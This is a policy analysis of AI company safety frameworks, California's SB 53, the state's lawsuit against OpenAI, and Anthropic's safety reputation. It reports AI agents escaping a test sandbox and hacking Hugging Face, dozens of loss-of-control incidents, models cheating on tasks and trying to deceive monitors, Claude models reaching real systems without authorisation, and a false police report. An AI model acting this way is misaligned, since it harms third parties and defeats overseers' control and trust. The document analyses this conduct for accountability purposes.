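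The Index and SaferAI agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the best frameworks and that the industry lacks measurable thresholds and independent audits. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain, although its own panel did the grading. They disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, mostly for more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models. The Index put Google DeepMind well ahead overall because it also counts research, testing and company conduct.

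That breadth makes it harder for a company to raise its Index score through well-drafted policies alone, since they can't undo a wrongful-death lawsuit. But the Index gives credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A careful company might refuse to endorse that call on principle. The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful and can't assess how well companies protect model weights.

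### How reporters and legislators use the grades

Some coverage of the Index went beyond the ranking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments and pointed out that governments had not yet replaced them with anything durable. WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. That description is unfair to Anthropic, which had published its reasons at length.

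Other outlets changed what the grades meant. In December 2025, a picture caption in The Independent said ChatGPT and Gemini had been rated, although the Index grades companies rather than products. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, introduced Anthropic as "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". The experts had given it a C+, the best of nine poor grades, so that description conveys the company's rank but not how low its grade was. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful and warned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

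Legislators seem to cite the Index far less than journalists do, if at all. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists dozens of press mentions of earlier editions, including in the *New York Times*, Reuters and *Nature*, but none in a hearing or a bill. The influence of legislation on the Index is easier to see, because the institute gave its reviewers summaries of the relevant laws in California, New York and Illinois, and of the European code, as background for their grading.

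### Do policymakers ask what a framework contains?

Policymakers have mostly asked companies to have a framework, although the Seoul commitments did list subjects that it should cover. California's law goes further by letting the state fine a company for breaking its own framework. That makes vague wording more attractive, since a company is less likely to break a framework that promises little.

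The European code is the main exception because it sets criteria that a framework must meet. The AI Office's first safety questions, in August 2026, were also about substance.

Two Republican and two Democratic US senators have asked for better contents in a related document, the model card. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Britt, they compared model cards to nutrition labels and asked companies to keep disclosing new safety information as it emerged. The comparison is a good one, but safety frameworks lack the common standard that makes nutrition labels work. Every food manufacturer has to report the same quantities in the same units, whereas each AI company chooses its own thresholds and often gives no number.

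### Frameworks as a way to learn

Defenders of early frameworks say companies wrote them to learn how to manage risks that nobody had managed before. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "living document" that it always meant to update. It also says the first version, from September 2023, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and informed the laws that now require them. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months later, which fits that account but doesn't prove it.

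Stelling and colleagues take this defence seriously. A framework too vague for outsiders to hold a company to account may still help the company develop its methods. They conclude that current frameworks suit experimentation better than accountability. Rigid promises can also distort a company's judgement, for example by tempting staff to interpret a test result as falling just below a threshold.

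The defence is most convincing for risk analysis, where even the best provisions combined would score only 39 percent and the necessary methods may not exist yet. It is much less convincing for governance, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and AI companies could appoint them without any new science.

Companies can also publish a record of what they learn. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, but xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons for the weaker wording that SaferAI found in their frameworks, so outsiders could not tell what, if anything, the two companies had learned.

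## California's framework law and the case against OpenAI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish their reasons for any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days of the change. California was the first state to pass a law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also requires companies to follow their frameworks, so a reporter who finds that a company has broken a commitment in its framework may have found a violation of the law.

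The first disputes have centred on OpenAI. In 2026 a watchdog twice accused the company of violating SB 53, and in November the state's attorney general sued it. The first page of the complaint cites two older laws.

### What SB 53 requires

The law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use.

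The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

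Companies choose their own rules on all ten subjects. For example, a framework has to describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, but the law does not specify what those thresholds should be.

| What a large developer must produce | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review at least once a year | Everyone |
| Report on each new model, with the results of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | By the day of release | Everyone, apart from redactions |
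| Summary of risks from models in internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |

The Seoul commitments set no clear deadline for model reports, so Google was able to argue about when its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was due. SB 53 sets a deadline, but it exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company could still try to avoid the deadline by calling a launch "experimental".

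The law also bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how well they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

The law sets up no routine inspections and does not require companies to hire auditors, so the Office of Emergency Services depends on what developers send it. The incident reports it receives are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly summaries it must publish from 2027 will be anonymized. Enforcement therefore starts when an outsider notices a discrepancy in public documents or an employee reports one. The law protects some employees who make such reports.

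The fines are small for companies of this size. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smallest company with framework duties could pay the maximum fine for one violation from a single day's revenue. If honouring its framework meant postponing a launch, a careless company could easily find it cheaper to break the framework, unless it was more worried about bad publicity or a larger lawsuit.

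The law is modest partly because its supporters had to compromise to pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener, and signed this one after legislators softened it in response to industry pressure. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong, but that the work isn't finished.

### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, a rating that roughly means a model could make large cyberattacks much easier to carry out.

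*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. The group said that a High rating in cybersecurity obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53.

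OpenAI had anticipated the objection. Near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. The framework could be read as requiring these safeguards before staff used any model with a High cybersecurity rating internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and therefore didn't need the safeguards.

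The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the framework set one condition or two. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be blaming the criteria instead of admitting it hadn't followed them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by someone with no stake in the dispute, had concluded that High capability in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. That favours the Midas Project's reading, but the "probably" gives OpenAI some support for saying the text was unclear.

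OpenAI disclosed in the system card that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's work only after it was done and would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal risks. So if a High rating was enough to require the safeguards, by its own account OpenAI did not have them.

OpenAI's second condition is also hard to test. The company acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. But testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's conclusion, though it doesn't prove autonomy, because the centre's specialists took part.

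OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two conditions differently. It had no definitive proof that the model had reached High capability in cybersecurity, but rated it High because it could not rule that out. On autonomy, it relied on the lack of evidence that the model had the ability. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

OpenAI's claim of ambiguity might help it defend its statements about its compliance in court, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, although a court could consider an honest misreading when setting the fine.

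OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by revising the framework before the launch and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public could not tell whether anyone with the power to check the allegation was doing so.

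### Three releases without risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its duties under the new law. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. Each tier has its own precautions.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's second complaint, that none of the three system cards assigned any tiers. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control.

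OpenAI again said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It told *Fortune* that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

That reply is reasonable for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in that area, the highest level in the older framework, so readers were clearly told of the danger even without a tier. The reply is much weaker for loss of control, because the older framework has no rating that could replace the missing tier.

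SB 53 also makes the omission hard for OpenAI to defend. If the company never assigned the tiers, it did not follow its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it probably broke the separate duty to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. OpenAI could argue that some tiers fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. That is plausible for manipulation, but the definition specifically includes a model's escape from its developer's control.

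The second complaint is stronger than the first because anyone can check whether a system card includes a tier, whereas the February dispute depended on the intended effect of three words. Both complaints are allegations rather than findings. The potential fine is also uncertain because the law doesn't specify how to count violations. The fine for three releases would be at most $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

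OpenAI now has two frameworks, so reporters checking whether it has broken its framework also have to specify which one they mean. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. In July, after OpenAI had published the new document, *Fortune* described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI may therefore have moved its better-known promises outside the part of the law that requires compliance, although misleading people about them would still be illegal.

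### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious of those promises concerns models that reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards while such a model is under development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI also pledged to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

That pledge became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents escaped a closed OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only days later, when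 Hugging Face told it.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several experts who thought at least one of the models had reached the Critical level. Johnston agreed this was the plain reading, but pointed out that the definition was vague about how severe the security flaws a model found had to be. OpenAI did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about the level, but said it was reviewing an "unprecedented incident" with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

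The incident also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity, and the agents had reportedly operated on their own for days. These facts seemed to meet both conditions in OpenAI's reading of its framework, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

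The law's text is a little broader than that, because a critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes evaluations that try to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The duty to report might therefore depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply escaped its notice. OpenAI's August request for a stricter SB 53 covered incidents of this kind.

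Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the state would have kept it confidential. The public learned about the break-in because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

### From subpoena to lawsuit

By the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta did not have to rely on SB 53's reporting rules to do this. The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

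On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In the press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. Neither requires a company to have published a framework. SB 53 is not cited there, but it could still be relevant because a breach of another statute can support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The state also alleges in the introduction that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what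 SB 53 prohibits.

According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI developed models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them.

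OpenAI has already acknowledged some of the underlying facts, while others are still only the state's account.

| Subject | What the state alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment | Its agents carried out the attack, which it calls unprecedented |
| Monitoring | OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before | It did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important |
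| Other incidents | OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | It gave this figure to the attorney general, according to the state |
| The investigation | OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office |

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the company post that contains the admission about monitoring. Together, the admission and OpenAI's late discovery of the attack are good evidence of a substance gap. Someone who believed that OpenAI constantly oversaw its experiments would not have expected another company to discover that OpenAI's agents had escaped. Whether OpenAI's statements were also illegal is for the court to decide.

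*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta describing the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The state also complains that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them, so little more than the number may be known about many, and some could have been trivial. Without a definition of losing control, or the number of tests OpenAI ran, the figure can't show how often its safeguards failed.

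The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties. Associated Press reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state calls risky. Those sums could be far larger than the fines in SB 53. In late November, when the case was a week old, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court had not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

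### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company had identified. He has a point, since Anthropic's and Meta's systems have done similar things. In November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. No company other than OpenAI has a published total comparable to the 80, so the number cannot show that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals.

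Pusateri also said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying when agents act against its instructions. Much of the evidence against the company comes from its own disclosures. The Midas Project's first complaint relied on OpenAI's system card, and Bonta's complaint draws on incidents that OpenAI reported voluntarily. If courts and reporters punish every admission, other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. But the 80 incidents were more than either OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found, so the company's voluntary disclosures were incomplete.

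The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is its decision not to release a model. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

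Shelving a finished model costs a company sales and gives competitors time to catch up, so it is a much more expensive way to show commitment to safety than publishing a framework. OpenAI's decision also suggests that its safety staff had some real authority. But a careless company might have done the same, because the state was investigating OpenAI's agents at the time and customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions. Outsiders also know about the test results only from OpenAI and people familiar with them. Outsiders could learn more from the decision if OpenAI published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, along with the results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

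### What legal powers add to reading the framework

The Midas Project found a condition that OpenAI had described as ambiguous and three system cards without the promised tiers, all by reading and without inside information. But readers could only compare one OpenAI document with another. SaferAI had ranked OpenAI's framework second among the twelve it scored, and a reader could not have learned from that score how often OpenAI's agents escaped.

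The attorney general could ask about events that OpenAI had not described publicly. He says the answers he received were incomplete, but even they included the total of more than 80, which no journalist or watchdog had obtained. Silence is also more informative in response to a subpoena. OpenAI broke no rule when it declined to tell *Fortune* whether its models had reached the Critical level, but a company that refuses a valid subpoena may have to explain its refusal to a judge.

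The lawsuit could produce much more evidence, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Three kinds of records would be especially useful: the logs and alerts from the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, any staff warnings about the test environment, and records of how OpenAI decided which safeguards its framework required. Together, these could show whether OpenAI knew its public assurances were wrong.

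SB 53 requires OpenAI to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models in internal use, so the state may already hold another useful record. Reporters can't read those summaries, but investigators could compare them with the dates of the 80 incidents to see whether OpenAI was telling the state about a danger it had not disclosed to the public.

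## Anthropic's reputation as the safety-focused company

OpenAI complained that California had singled it out, and the complaint had some basis. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, but the state's lawsuit names only OpenAI. The two companies may have behaved differently, or Anthropic's reputation as the leading AI company that cares most about safety may have earned it milder treatment than another company would get for the same conduct.

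### Where the label came from

Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues and started Anthropic with them the following year. His private notes, which the *New Yorker* obtained, show that he already distrusted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That is weak evidence of how carefully Anthropic works, because people who fall out with a chief executive often found a rival company, and Anthropic has made its founders very rich.

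Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but kept it off the market until March 2023. CSET treated the delay as a costly signal. A company interested only in growth would have been reluctant to give a competitor a head start of more than three months. But outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that safety was the reason, because a product held back for safety looks much like one that isn't ready.

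In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts eleven companies that followed. Anthropic's reputation for safety therefore rests partly on real influence over how the industry documents its safety work.

Reporters mostly use the "safety-focused" label to introduce the company quickly, as Krishan did with "the safest AI company in the world". There is less evidence that legislators rely on it. The policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought Anthropic's scaling policy had influenced officials, but their evidence was second-hand.

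### The promise to stop

The 2023 policy tied safeguards to what models could do. If a model could give serious help with a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have a matching set of protections, which it called an AI Safety Level. It activated the third level in May 2025, with filters that block dangerous questions and answers, but left later levels largely undefined. Anthropic described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind.

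The promise had an exception in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it. The gap between that impression and the actual policy lasted sixteen months.

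On 24 February 2026 Anthropic closed the gap by dropping the promise.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Since 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above an acceptable level | Implied pause in training and release | No promise to pause |
| Third-level protections, already in place | Required | Still promised, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting model weights from hackers working for governments | Promised for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
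| AI that could replace a junior researcher | Anthropic would make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No threshold at this level |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public list of specific goals, which are not binding |
| Overall risk | No regular assessment | A risk report every three to six months |

In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and Jared Kaplan made the same argument to *TIME*. In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results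 came in. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they mostly had not.

Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director who led the rewrite, raised another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is a serious objection to rigid promises, and it applies to every company with a similar framework.

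Competition is a weaker reason to break a promise. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to stop matters only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge before the pledge had required a pause. But announcing the change in advance was more honest than waiting for a crisis and then using the footnote.

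Semafor reported that Anthropic had "dropped its pledge to pause development," which is fair. But it also described the old rule as a binary trigger that required certainty that the AI would be safe, which makes the pledge sound much firmer than it was. Anthropic had promised only to keep risk acceptable, and the pledge included an exception.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment nobody will follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They welcome the risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and note that the company did not weaken any existing protection. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

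Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments that the company considered the danger serious, which a risk report that admits the danger but justifies the release won't do as well. They point out that Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget or number of staff for its new goals. Instead it sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Critics of the rewrite were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that it broke promises people had relied on for important decisions.

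Anthropic seems to have lost little commercially by going back on its best-known promise. Its valuation was $380 billion in early 2026, and by October investors were discussing one close to $2 trillion, though growth on that scale has other causes.

The new policy also gave readers little reason to expect what Anthropic did next. It left out hacking, which the old version had listed only as an ability under "active assessment". Six weeks later, in its most prominent act of caution that year, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of the model's hacking ability.

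### METR's reviews

The February policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. The "highly capable" standard is very demanding, and Anthropic asked METR for reviews before its models met it.

In October 2025, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR read unredacted drafts, asked for more evidence, and agreed that the risk was low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but called several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR found that the company's report did not adequately support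 this claim, but agreed with it because of other evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was more pessimistic than its predecessor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further lapses, including agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. These disclosures are to Anthropic's credit, but eleven months is a long gap in protections that the company had promised to maintain whatever its competitors did.

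Anthropic argues that its models are probably not very good at causing harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment it knows about would do little damage. It also argues that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit most kinds of harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than someone reading only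 that version would conclude.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Models' limited ability is reassuring only until they improve, and METR soon found that they were improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more private data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's own help with the research probably caused most of the increase. The estimate is very uncertain, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

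In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it found that the August report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research twice that year. Before February, the first threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The February policy replaced this with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Since July, the threshold has applied when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI.

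METR's central estimate of a doubling is close to that threshold, and its range extends to both sides of it. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Anthropic had told prospective investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests outside scrutiny may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic already expected to cross the threshold soon.

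### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR stated that it had never intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

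The objection about authority is correct, because a bank examiner can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only write about what it sees. The objection about friendships is harder to assess. METR worked more closely with the company between October 2025 and November 2026, yet its reviews became more critical, which one would not expect if it were protecting its friends.

Secrecy is a bigger limitation. In the November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable aim for a safety-minded company, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell how much of the evidence Anthropic removed for each reason.

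### Reputation against measurements

Four published comparisons offer a rough check on whether Anthropic deserves to be ranked above its rivals on safety. Three of them, the audit of the White House commitments, SaferAI's scoring of frameworks and the AI Safety Index, rely mostly on what companies publish. The fourth, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures what models do. Launched by the security startup Gray Swan in early December 2026, it records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

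| Comparison | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, to December 2024 | 80% | 83% | 77% |
| SaferAI's framework scores, 2025 | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | C+ | C | C |
| Gray Swan, share of runs with cheating (lower is better) | 4.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% |

Anthropic comes first in two comparisons and second to OpenAI in the other two. It therefore deserves its reputation as one of the top companies on safety, but the gap between it and OpenAI is smaller than that reputation suggests. Their frameworks' scores differ by one percentage point, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did about five times better on cheating than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

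The cheating figures need care because they describe particular models, and two models from one company can differ far more than the best models of two rivals. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan's figure for OpenAI is for the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had shelved after poor alignment tests. A low rate of cheating also doesn't show that a company contains its experiments safely, as events at OpenAI over the summer showed.

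### Similar conduct, different treatment?

The best test of whether Anthropic's safety reputation protects it from criticism is to compare how people responded when it and another company did much the same thing. The hacking incidents of 2026 come closest to allowing that comparison.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. It found the fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January, in August while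 gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. A test by the AI Security Institute helps show why the explanation was too simple. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error, while the model tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

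Officials mostly treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. The FTC and the European Commission are looking into both companies. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the exception, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's reputation protected it, because OpenAI's case was also worse in an important way. OpenAI learned about the attack from the victim, whereas Anthropic found its four cases by searching its own records.

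Anthropic had already done something similar when OpenAI wrote a separate framework for California's law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms from Nathan Calvin of Encode, who called Anthropic's version weaker than its scaling policy and said it contained nothing binding about models in internal use. The Midas Project filed its complaints against OpenAI because the company appeared to have broken its own rules, not because it had two sets of them.

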